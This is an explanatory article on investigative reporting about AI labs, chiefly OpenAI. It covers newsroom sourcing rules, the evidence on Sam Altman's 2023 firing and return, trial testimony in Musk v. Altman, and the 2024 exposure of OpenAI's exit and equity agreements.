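# Investigative journalism on OpenAI and other leading AI labs

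## What is investigative reporting on AI labs, and who does it?

Investigative reporting on AI labs uncovers what the companies building the most capable AI systems have not disclosed. Its main subjects are OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and its rivals Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. This reporting grew quickly after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and faster still after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and reinstated him five days later. Much of it covers the companies' internal affairs, such as who controls them and what their staff are allowed to say.

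Investigative reporting typically produces exposés, reports that uncover something important a company had not disclosed. In May 2024, for example, the news site Vox revealed the contracts that OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign. Most news about AI labs is not investigative, but readers easily confuse the two.

A product story passes on what a company is about to offer. EconoTimes, the business site that published *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), also ran a notice, citing Altman, that OpenAI planned to release a model named GPT-6.2 Cyber on its own platform and, the same day, on Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models. An interview lets a company's leader answer questions on the record, but even if the questions are hard, the leader chooses what to reveal. In *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*,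 Garfinkle (2026) recounts how Altman told the editor-in-chief of *Fortune* that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026.

Companies publish their own disclosures, sometimes because the law requires it. On October 26, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had filed the registration statement US law requires before an initial public offering. A court filing sets out what one side in a lawsuit alleges. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later sued it, asked a court in April 2026 to reverse the company's restructuring. He lost the next month because the jury found that he had sued too late, which leaves open whether his allegations were true.

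### Where the material comes from

The most revealing material usually comes from current or former employees. Staff read the internal messages, attend the meetings and sign the contracts, and a few of them risk talking to reporters or handing over copies. The Washington Post accepts in its policy on sources (reproduced in Accountable Journalism's *North America*) that people will often refuse to describe corruption or high-level disagreements in their own organisations if they could lose their jobs for being named.

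Leaked documents are stronger evidence than recollection because they record the exact wording and date, but whoever leaked them chose which ones to leak. The Associated Press, the American wire service, therefore requires reporters whose stories depend on leaked documents to describe, as far as possible, how the documents came to light.

Reporters also use court records. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over emails and its executives to testify under oath, and some of that material becomes public. Musk's suit made correspondence among OpenAI's founders public years after they wrote it. A reporter who quotes an exhibit rarely has to prove that it is genuine, but the lawyers on each side chose their exhibits to win a case.

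Public filings can be among a reporter's most exact sources. In December 2026 the New York Times obtained a tax filing from the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. According to the Times report, which Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes at length, the nonprofit began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended it with roughly $167 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to shares. It gave away about $41 million that year. The story is a borderline exposé, since no insider had to break a promise and the company had reported the figures to the tax authority, but few readers would have seen them if a reporter hadn't looked.

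### How reporters check it

Reporters first look for a second source who knows about the matter independently. Two employees who heard the same account from the same manager count as one source. Documents help settle differences between people's memories. Signed documents are even better, because a signature ties a named executive to the text and makes it harder for that executive to claim ignorance, which mattered in the reporting on OpenAI's exit agreements.

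Before publication, the reporter presents the findings to the company and asks for comment. The company can then correct mistakes, and its answer can itself be evidence. In June 2024, a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter about confidentiality agreements, and the New York Times asked OpenAI for a response. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) reproduced the statement, in which a spokeswoman expressed pride in the company's safety record, agreed that debate was important, and did not dispute that the agreements existed. Readers can compare what a company denies with what the article alleges, though silence on a point is weaker evidence than an admission.

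### What anonymous sources can and cannot establish

Much of this reporting depends on anonymous sources, and large newsrooms have written rules for using them. AP (2024) allows anonymous material only if it is information rather than opinion, it is vital to the report, the source will provide it only on condition of anonymity, and the source is reliable and in a position to have "direct knowledge". AP's shorter guide to the same rules requires a source in a position to have "accurate information". This is a looser test, because an engineer who hears about a board meeting from a colleague may have accurate information about it without direct knowledge.

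Both AP and the Washington Post also require an editor to know who the source is, so someone in the newsroom can identify the "people familiar with the matter" even though readers can't. This is a real safeguard, but readers can't check it, and newsrooms don't always follow their own rules. In a letter written before the AI boom and published in Poynter's *Romenesko Letters*, the press critic Jay Rosen noted that the ombudsmen of the Times and the Post had often said both papers violated their own policies on anonymous sources. Rosen suspected that one reason was competition for stories, which is fierce in coverage of OpenAI.

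Used well, anonymous sources can establish what happened, such as whether a meeting took place, a memo exists or a company is considering a plan, but they are much weaker evidence of why it happened. In June 2026, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) relayed a report that OpenAI might put off its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares to the general public, because Altman was holding out for a trillion-dollar valuation. In September Altman confirmed the delay to *Fortune*, but gave safety as the reason and called the present "an ill-advised moment to go public".

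Neither account of Altman's motive is well established. He had an obvious interest in the explanation that made him look better. As Garfinkle notes, he was also responding to the alarm that followed a researcher's public resignation from Anthropic the week before, which cannot explain a delay already under discussion in June. The June report's unnamed sources may have been guessing at his motive.

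When one outlet publishes a scoop and dozens of others rewrite it, readers can also mistake the repetition for wide agreement. *Using Confidential Sources*, from RTDNA, the professional body for American broadcast journalists, tells members to credit the outlet that did the reporting and to describe that outlet's sources as clearly as they can. If the rewrites follow this advice, a reader can trace thirty articles back to the two or three people they all rely on.

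### Who does the reporting

National newspapers such as the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post have the lawyers and staff for long investigations, and their stories reach politicians. The wire services, chiefly Reuters and AP, sell their reports to other outlets, so one story can appear in hundreds of places. Magazines such as the New Yorker, the Atlantic and Wired publish less often and at greater length, and reconstructions of a whole episode tend to appear there.

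The specialist press is smaller and closer to the industry. The Information, a subscription site, focuses on the business of technology companies and is often first to report on their internal finances. 404 Media, which four former Vice journalists founded in 2023, leans towards stories about the misuse of technology and its effects on ordinary people. Transformer covers AI policy and the politics around it. Platformer, Casey Newton's newsletter, covers technology companies.

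Newton's piece on the June 2024 letter is a good example of what a specialist adds. The Times had interviewed the signatories, and Vox had already exposed the contracts. Newton credited both, then asked why the signatories had offered so few specific allegations. He found a possible answer in the letter itself, where they complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from saying more. He sympathized with them but thought their public case was thin. Funding is a separate matter, and some of these newsrooms have contracts with the companies they cover.

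Books take the longest to report, and the best-known example is *Empire of AI* (2025) by Karen Hao, a journalist who had visited OpenAI's offices for *MIT Technology Review* about two years before ChatGPT existed. By the book's own account, quoted in C-VILLE Weekly's *Karen Hao’s new book explores the impact of artificial intelligence*, Hao drew on "over 300 interviews with around 260 people" and a large body of correspondence and documents. Justin Hendrix, who interviewed Hao for the site Tech Policy Press, also mentions seven years of reporting. OpenAI declined to cooperate, and Altman publicly criticised the book. Hao also travelled to places including Kenya, where contract workers had sorted violent and sexual text for OpenAI.

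The number of interviews is impressive, but if the total was not far above 300, Hao spoke to most of the 260 people only once. Keach Hagey's *The Optimist*, a biography of Altman from about the same time, drew largely on the same sources, so agreement between the two books is weaker evidence than it would be if their sources were independent. In November 2025, after the writer Andy Masley and others had checked the figures, Hao acknowledged that her book overstated the water use of a data centre in Chile by a factor of 1,000 because of a unit conversion error. The error damages the book's argument about water but not its account of OpenAI's internal disputes, which rests on different evidence.

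### How OpenAI is organised

OpenAI's unusual structure explains much of the reporting on it. The company began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a business under the nonprofit to raise money, with a cap on what investors could earn. The nonprofit's board controlled the business, so a few directors with no duty to maximise profit could dismiss the head of one of the world's most valuable start-ups.

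On October 28, 2025, OpenAI reorganised after almost a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company with a legal duty to pursue a stated mission and to consider people other than its shareholders. The Foundation appoints the Group's directors and can replace them at any time. At the closing, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors 47%. By 2026, the Foundation's stake had fallen to about 22.5% and Microsoft's to about 23.3%. Fortune (2025) also reported that the nonprofit kept control.

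That control may be weaker in practice than on paper. Under the October 2025 arrangement, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the Group's board, so nearly everyone who would have to overrule the business was also running it. OpenAI promised that within a year a second director would serve only on the Foundation's board. The structure helps reporters because American nonprofits, unlike ordinary start-ups, must file tax returns that the public can read.

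### Why private companies reveal less

In the United States, a listed company, meaning one whose shares trade on a stock exchange, must publish audited accounts every year, results every quarter, and prompt notice of major events, and its investors can sue if it misleads them. A private company has almost none of these obligations to the public. When OpenAI raised money in November 2026, Deutscher (2026) covered it under the headline *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. "Reportedly" usually means that the figure came from unnamed people or from another outlet, and that the company had not announced it.

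When Anthropic went public that autumn, its prospectus, the document that describes a company to future shareholders, disclosed information about its finances, as Revell reported in *Anthropic files SEC paperwork as AI giant prepares for major IPO* (2026). Anthropic completed its offering in November and raised $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion that Musk's SpaceX, now the owner of xAI, had raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026). Google and Meta have been listed for years, but their accounts combine the AI lab's finances with those of a far larger business.

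When an AI company is listed on a stock exchange, reporters learn more about its finances than about its conduct, because disclosure rules are written for investors. The rules cover revenue, debts and known risks to the share price. A dispute over whether a model was safe to release, or the terms on which a researcher left, may never appear in a quarterly report. Reporters still need people to tell them about those matters, and the companies have contracts that discourage people from talking.

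A non-disclosure agreement forbids someone to reveal specified information. Nearly every technology company uses them, usually to protect trade secrets. A non-disparagement agreement forbids someone to criticise the company, even with facts that are already public. A former employee bound by one could not safely say that a damaging newspaper story about the company was right.

These contracts have force because AI labs pay staff partly in equity, a stake in the company that employees earn in stages. Vested equity is the part an employee has already earned, and most people would assume that nobody can take it back. Employees of a listed company can usually sell vested shares on any trading day. Those at a private company generally have to wait for a tender offer, when the company lets current and former staff sell their equity. Until then, a stake worth millions on paper may provide no cash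 for everyday expenses. A company that can cancel vested equity, or decide who takes part in the next tender offer, therefore has leverage over people long after they leave.

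## What did reporters find out about the firing and return of Sam Altman in November 2023?

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board removed Altman as chief executive with minutes' notice. In its announcement, OpenAI (2023) gave one reason, that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but no example. Four directors made the decision. Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder. The other three held no equity in the company: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University centre on technology and security. The board named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive and removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chairman. Brockman resigned within hours.

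Investors and executives spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. On Sunday night the board instead replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. On Monday Microsoft offered Altman and Brockman a new research team to lead, and 745 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever also signed it and apologised publicly. Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return under a new board, with Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, as chairman and the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo as the other members. Reporters established this sequence almost as it happened, but took more than two years to establish the reasons for it.

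### The first days

Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel published "Inside the Chaos at OpenAI" in the Atlantic on November 19, during the negotiations. They had interviewed ten current and former employees, who described a company divided since the release of ChatGPT. Some staff saw its 100 million users as proof that OpenAI should build and sell more products. Others saw people using the technology in unexpected and sometimes abusive ways, and wanted to slow down. In this account, Altman and Brockman were in the first group and Sutskever was in the second.

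Some readers took this reporting as the explanation for the firing. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) called it outstanding and thought it "strongly supports the theory" that a dispute about speed and safety was the underlying cause. But interviews with staff are much better evidence of the mood in a company than of what four directors said to each other in private. Hao was more cautious. When Hendrix (2023), in *The Saga at OpenAI*, asked her on November 22 whether anyone knew why the board had acted, she answered that "we have no idea, absolutely no idea". She said there had been plenty of leaks, but it was unclear who was driving them.

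On November 21, The New York Times reported that directors had disagreed for months about who should fill the board's empty seats. It said Altman had confronted Toner over a research paper she had co-written, which he thought criticised OpenAI and favoured Anthropic, and that Sutskever was among the leaders who then discussed removing her. The Times also reported that Toner had told executives after the firing that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. All of this came from unnamed people, but it was specific enough for later evidence to confirm or refute.

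### The Q* report

On the evening of November 22, after Altman had been reinstated, Reuters published a more dramatic explanation for the firing, in a story that TechCentral republished in full. Two people told Reuters that several researchers had written to the board before the firing, warning of a discovery that could threaten humanity. According to the story, the discovery came from a project called Q* (pronounced "Q star"), whose model could solve maths problems at the level of school pupils. Reuters said it had not seen the letter, could not verify what Q* could do, and got no reply from the staff said to have written it. Its sources described the letter as one of several grievances.

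The earliest version of the Reuters report made a stronger claim. Its headline, preserved as the title of a thread on the forum LessWrong, was *Sam Altman's ouster at OpenAI was precipitated by letter to board about AI breakthrough*. That version also said Murati had told employees that the letter "precipitated the board's actions". An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted in The Verge's *A recent OpenAI breakthrough on the path to AGI* (2023), replied that Murati had only told staff what the media were reporting and had not commented on whether it was true.

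A source told The Verge that the board never received such a letter and that research progress played no part in the firing. A week later, according to AllSides' *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023), two people familiar with the board's thinking told the news site The Messenger the same thing and doubted that anyone had written the letter. Pixel Envy's *About That OpenAI 'Breakthrough'* pointed out that the magazine Fast Company had published the breakthrough theory two days before Reuters did, based on speculation by unnamed X users. Even OpenAI employees could have gotten the idea from the news.

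Reuters was right that Q* existed. In July 2024 it reported that OpenAI had renamed the project Strawberry, and that September the company released o1, the reasoning model that came out of it. The claim that a letter about Q* helped cause the firing is much less well supported. When Toner and Sutskever later gave their reasons under oath, they cited Altman's conduct rather than a discovery.

### The fuller accounts

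In December 2023 the Washington Post reported that senior employees' complaints to the board about Altman were a major factor in his firing. The employees described him as psychologically abusive and blamed him for delays. The report traced the origin of the crisis to the company's own leadership rather than the board. In the New Yorker the same month, Charles Duhigg gave a possible example of what the board meant by "not consistently candid". Altman had approached directors one by one about replacing Toner, and when they compared notes, some felt he had misrepresented their views to each other.

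The Times identified Murati in March 2024 as one of the executives who had raised concerns. Her lawyer denied that she had tried to get Altman fired. In May, Toner became the first of the former directors to explain the firing publicly in detail, on a podcast. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not disclosed his ownership of OpenAI's start-up investment fund, and that he had given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Toner had an interest in justifying her vote, but unlike the earlier sources she put her name to the allegations, and Altman could answer them.

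By then OpenAI had declared the matter closed. Taylor and Summers had hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and on March 8, 2024 OpenAI published a short summary of the firm's conclusions. According to the summary, the old board had acted within its discretion, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The lawyers attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Altman rejoined the board.

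A board may dismiss a chief executive for conduct that does not require dismissal, so the finding does not show that Altman was blameless or that the directors were wrong to fire him. A breakdown of trust is also consistent with the board's original complaint, since people often lose trust in someone they believe has misled them. OpenAI did not release any of the evidence, so readers could not check the summary against it. The New Yorker later reported that there was no written report, although many employees and executives had expected one. Altman recalled that new directors had heard the details in oral briefings, but someone involved disputed this.

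In March 2025 Keach Hagey published an account in the Wall Street Journal adapted from her biography of Altman. She reported that Sutskever had waited for the board's membership to change before making the case against Altman to the independent directors, in long documents made up largely of screenshots from Murati. Hao's *Empire of AI*, published in May, gave a similar account drawn largely from the same sources. In it, both Sutskever and Murati told directors that they did not trust Altman to lead OpenAI to artificial general intelligence.

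### The New Yorker investigation

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published the longest magazine account in the New Yorker in April 2026, headlined "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?" *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026), a podcast from the legal site Lawfare, gives the article's length as 16,000 words, and AI Directory says the reporters interviewed more than 100 people. They also drew on Sutskever's memos, about seventy pages of internal messages, annotations and photographs, which alleged that Altman had misrepresented facts to executives and directors, particularly about safety. Another source was notes by Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI until the end of 2020 and then co-founded Anthropic.

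Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quotes Farrow and Marantz's description of the documents, taken together, as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Amodei's notes are useful because he left almost three years before the firing, so his complaints cannot have come from the quarrels of 2023. However, he runs OpenAI's closest competitor. The documents are good evidence that senior colleagues distrusted Altman and wrote down why at the time, but they can't show that those colleagues understood every episode correctly.

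Some of this was already public. Sutskever had given a deposition (sworn testimony taken before a trial) on October 1, 2025, which became public that autumn and included the memo's opening charge, that Altman "exhibits a consistent pattern of lying". According to the deposition, the memo was 52 pages long and there was a separate memo about Brockman, which may explain the New Yorker's higher figure.

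During the five days, according to the article, Altman ran his campaign to return from his house in San Francisco, with help from Chris Lehane, a communications consultant, and Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb. Chesky sent a journalist negative information about the board, which partly answers the question Hao raised in 2023 about who was behind the leaks. The article also reported that Altman told Murati his allies were looking for damaging material on her and others responsible for the firing. Altman said he did not remember telling her that.

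### What witnesses said under oath

Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI reached trial in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. The dispute was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, but Musk's lawyers also wanted to show that Altman was dishonest, so they questioned nearly everyone involved in the firing. For the first time, readers could compare the reports from anonymous sources with sworn testimony from named people.

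Sutskever was perhaps the most valuable witness. He told the court that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, Reuters reported, and in his deposition he said OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. Any financial bias should therefore have favored the company. Several earlier stories can be checked fairly directly against the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*.

| First reported by | What reporters wrote | What Sutskever said | Result |
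|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times, 2023 | OpenAI's leaders discussed removing Toner from the board | He discussed it with Altman and at one point supported it | Confirmed |
| New York Times, 2023 | Toner said the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission | She did, and more directly than that | Confirmed |
| The Information, 2023 | The board approached Anthropic about a merger | There were talks that weekend, but he did not know who made the first approach | Partly confirmed |
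| Washington Post, 2023 | Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman once ran, pushed him out over similar conduct | He had this second-hand and never checked it | Open |
| Wall Street Journal, 2025 | Sutskever waited for a board that was less friendly to Altman | True | Confirmed |
| Wall Street Journal, 2025 | He expected employees to cheer the firing | He expected no strong feelings either way | Corrected |

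Y Combinator co-founder Paul Graham has publicly denied that the firm fired Altman. According to early reports, Amodei turned down a merger between Anthropic and OpenAI. Sutskever remembered Anthropic's leaders as excited about taking over OpenAI's leadership but worried about practical obstacles, and he described the talks as "extremely" brief. He opposed the merger and recalled Toner as its strongest supporter, though he cautioned that much of this account was from memory.

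Sutskever's deposition also weakened his own memo. Most or all of the screenshots had come from Murati, and Sutskever had not checked her stories with the people involved. In one section, he accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI executive responsible for legal matters, thought GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review. Sutskever had never asked Kwon, and did not know whether the review had taken place. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". Murati is the only source for many of the episodes, so the memo does not independently confirm her account of them.

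Murati described that episode in recorded testimony. According to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*, she said Altman had told her that the legal department did not think the safety board needed to review a new model. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said no, explaining that she had checked with Kwon. Her testimony matches the New Yorker's account, though she also described the discrepancy more mildly, as a "misalignment".

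She was harsher elsewhere. When asked whether Altman had been honest with her by the autumn of 2023, she paused for a long time and said "not always", according to an account quoted in Futurism's *Under Oath*. She also complained that Altman was "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to a Reuters report in Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

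Murati's own role is less clear. Sutskever testified that he and Murati had long discussed removing Altman, which supports the Times story of March 2024. His testimony does not quite contradict her lawyer's denial, because passing screenshots to a colleague is different from asking the board to fire someone. After the firing, she was in touch with Altman, who texted to ask whether things were going well or badly. "Sam this is very bad," she replied. Field, in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, judged that the exhibits mostly made Murati's story more confusing.

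Toner and McCauley gave evidence that did not depend on Murati. Toner said in video testimony that no single event had led to the firing, and that the pattern concerned Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). Robertson and Lopatto, covering the trial for The Verge, reported her saying that she had found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. McCauley supported Duhigg's story about the attempt to remove Toner, saying that Altman had lied to another director about what McCauley wanted, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*.

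The testimony of Shivon Zilis, a director until 2023, is weaker support. She said one of her doubts about Altman's candour concerned a proposed deal with Helion, a fusion energy company in which he and Brockman had invested. But *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reported that the two men had disclosed their interest and did not vote on the deal. Zilis also has four children with Musk.

Reporters could still misreport evidence given in open court. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Murati accused Musk of "creating chaos" among executives, while Reuters reports that she accused Altman. Reuters is almost certainly right, since her complaints were about Altman's management. Reuters also wrote that Sutskever spent about a year gathering evidence. But in his deposition he said that he had considered removing Altman for at least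 a year, and that he compiled the screenshots after the independent directors asked for them.

On May 18, 2026, the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so the judge could have decided differently, but Michigan Public (2026) reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The jurors did not have to decide whether Altman had been honest with his board or, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, whether Microsoft had aided a breach of trust.

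### Altman's answer and his defenders

Altman denied the central charge in court. He testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and blamed "misunderstandings", according to ABC7 Bay Area's *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He said he was unaware of some of the specific accusations. Quartz (2026) reported that he called the firing an "incredible betrayal" and complained that the board had told him little except that he had been less than forthcoming. That complaint is fair, since the board's public statement was no more specific.

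Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who had helped bring Altman back, told the court that the directors' handling of the firing was "amateur city" and that he "never got clarity" about Altman's alleged lack of candour, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. Sutskever partly agreed, calling the process rushed and blaming the board's inexperience. His memo had suggested people for the directors to interview, but he knew of no discussion about following up. The board therefore had a weaker case than it could have had when employees and investors demanded one, though the poor process doesn't make the allegations false.

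The employees' letter is the most impressive evidence in Altman's favour, but also the easiest to misread, because employees had reasons to sign it besides support for him. Sutskever said he signed to keep the company from being destroyed. Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's safety staff, told the jury that she signed because she feared everyone would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Many signatories also had money at stake, because the firing had endangered a tender offer that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The letter shows that almost everyone wanted the company to survive, which by that Monday seemed to require Altman. Some signatories surely admired him as well, but we can't tell how many from the letter.

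### Candour, safety, speed or a personal quarrel?

Lack of candour is the best-supported explanation for the firing. The board gave it on the first day, two of the four directors who voted have described it in similar terms under oath, and McCauley and Murati added examples of their own. They disagree with Altman partly about how to describe his behaviour. When asked what the lie was in one episode, Sutskever said that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run. A sympathetic colleague might call that avoiding an argument, but this may have done little to reassure a part-time board that depended on its chief executive for information.

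The evidence is mixed on whether safety concerns led to the firing. Shear said when he took over that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety, and OpenAI gave the same account in its summary of the law firm's review. Yet some of the alleged deceptions were about safety procedures, and Sutskever testified that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe artificial general intelligence. Concern about safety probably helps explain why the directors thought dishonesty was intolerable at OpenAI in particular, even if they did not object to any specific release.

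The evidence that commercial pace caused the firing is weaker. The division that Hao and Warzel described was real, and Reuters's sources listed hasty commercialisation among the board's grievances. But Toner testified that her complaint about ChatGPT was that nobody had told the board, which would have been just as serious if the product had been safe and had launched a year later.

Personal conflict certainly played some part. Altman had reduced Sutskever's role in October 2023, and the dispute over Toner's paper came in the same weeks. Sutskever thought it was odd for a director to publish the paper. But he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, so the October demotion cannot have given him the idea. The board's membership better explains the timing. Three directors, Zilis, the investor Reid Hoffman and the former congressman Will Hurd, had left during 2023, and Sutskever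 said he had been waiting until a majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

### How little readers could know at the time

While the dispute was unresolved, the public had the board's brief announcement and many leaks. Even Shear, who was then running the company, had been unable to get the board's detailed reasons in writing, according to a news report quoted in the LessWrong thread on the Q* story. The directors said almost nothing while Altman and his allies talked to journalists, so even honest reporters working fast were bound to hear more from Altman's side.

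The evidence that would have helped arrived long after the decision. Duhigg's example of misrepresentation appeared within weeks, Toner's account after six months, Hagey's description of the memo after sixteen, and testimony at trial after two and a half years. By the time of the trial, all the old directors except D'Angelo had long since left, and OpenAI had reorganised as a public benefit corporation. Speed also made some of the early coverage less reliable. The Q* story, one of the most memorable reports of that week, gave one of the least reliable accounts of the board's motives.

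Sutskever had sent his memo to the three independent directors as a disappearing email because he feared it would leak. If it had leaked that weekend, OpenAI's employees could at least have read the accusations and checked some of them with the colleagues named in the memo before signing the letter.

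## How were OpenAI's exit agreements exposed in 2024, and how did the company respond?

Six months after Altman's return, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, resigned in the same week. Former employees said very little in public about why. On May 17, the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) offered an explanation for their silence in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*. She had seen OpenAI's exit contract, which barred departing employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from admitting that the ban existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

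The contract stayed secret for years because its secrecy clause barred people who had signed it from warning colleagues who had yet to leave. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently quit over the company's approach to safety, could talk about it because he had refused to sign. He confirmed publicly that he had given up equity that might have made him rich by refusing.

OpenAI missed Piper's deadline for comment. It then sent a statement saying it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Piper's sources thought this was a new policy, but when she asked about this, a spokesperson replied only that "this statement reflects reality".

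On Saturday Altman apologised on X. He admitted that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, repeated that OpenAI had never used it, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". In a message to staff that also leaked, Jason Kwon, by then chief strategy officer, said that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

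### The signatures

Vox published Piper's second report on May 22, along with copies of the main documents. She had obtained hundreds of pages, including a second set of exit papers that OpenAI had sent to a former employee who challenged the first. The company had cited another document as the source of its authority over his equity, and Piper found Altman's signature three times on its signature page.

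That document, dated April 10, 2023, was the governing agreement of Aestas, the holding company through which staff owned their equity. Other executives had signed the exit papers. The names of Kwon and Diane Yoon, the head of personnel, were on the letter requiring departing employees to sign a release or lose their units. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the release.

Altman signed three times on the same page, once for the company that managed Aestas and twice on behalf of its members, so the three signatures are no more incriminating than one. The clause about cancelling equity is on page 51 of a long legal agreement, and chief executives do sign such agreements without reading every page. The signatures therefore show that Altman was responsible for the clause and had every chance to know about it, but not that he did. In *OpenAI Fallout*, a detailed commentary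 on the affair, Mowshowitz (2024) found it implausible that he didn't know, because lawyers do not normally add such an unusual term without consulting the client.

Mowshowitz pointed out that Piper had published exit papers with the same terms, signed by Lightcap, from as late as April 29. If Kwon's team noticed the problem in mid-April, OpenAI should have stopped using the papers then. When Vox asked OpenAI whether Altman's denial contradicted his signature, the company did not answer.

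### How the clauses worked together

OpenAI staff held units in Aestas, LLC rather than ordinary shares. Under OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), anyone who left had 60 days to sign a general release of claims, or the company would cancel their units, including vested ones. A general release is normally a promise not to sue over past events, and many employers ask for one. But the agreement also required the release to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", so OpenAI could decide later what else to put in it.

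The release that OpenAI (2024) gave departing employees in spring 2024 let them keep their vested units in return for signing (paragraph 1). Paragraph 10 required them to keep the terms secret "now and forever" from everyone except their lawyer, accountant, tax adviser and immediate family. Paragraph 14 prohibited disparaging or derogatory statements made in a way likely to harm OpenAI's reputation, with no exception for true statements and no end date. If OpenAI could prove a breach, paragraph 11 let it take back the equity and claim damages and legal fees.

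The release also became void unless the employee signed it within seven days, although the Aestas agreement allowed 60. Vox found this deadline in two cases. One employee asked for an extra week to review the papers, and another asked for two. OpenAI's representatives resisted, and one wrote that the company was "just doing things by the book". According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI gave more time whenever someone insisted, but an employee who had not yet found a lawyer was unlikely to know this.

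After the man challenged the first set of papers, OpenAI gave him new ones that no longer mentioned cancelling his units. Instead, the company warned that he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. The Aestas agreement gave OpenAI this power too, because the manager of Aestas chose the date and price of each tender offer and who could sell. Another clause let the company buy out a former employee at any time, at what it called fair market value.

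### What one employee stood to lose

Suppose an engineer left OpenAI on March 1, 2024, with vested units that would sell for $2 million in a tender offer. The terms in the table come from the leaked documents.

| What happens | What it costs her |
|---|---|
| She signs by March 8 and never criticises OpenAI | No money, but she gives up her freedom to criticise the company or mention the agreement |
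| She signs, later publishes a critical essay, and OpenAI proves a breach | Up to $2 million in equity, plus damages with no stated limit and OpenAI's legal fees |
| She refuses, and OpenAI applies the 60-day rule | The whole $2 million: she has until April 30 to sign, but the cancellation then counts from March 1, the day she left |
| She refuses, and OpenAI only keeps her out of tender offers | Nothing on paper, but she can't sell any of it |
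| OpenAI buys her out | The difference between $2 million and whatever counts as fair market value |

If OpenAI kept her out of tender offers, it could still truthfully say that it had never taken anyone's equity.

The buyout clause worried people because of a tax form. In CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024), former employees said that whenever they received units, they had to declare to the tax authority that the fair market value was $0. Some asked whether OpenAI could therefore take their units for nothing. This was perhaps the least likely danger, since a value declared when units are granted need not still apply years later. OpenAI said it had never forced a repurchase at $0.

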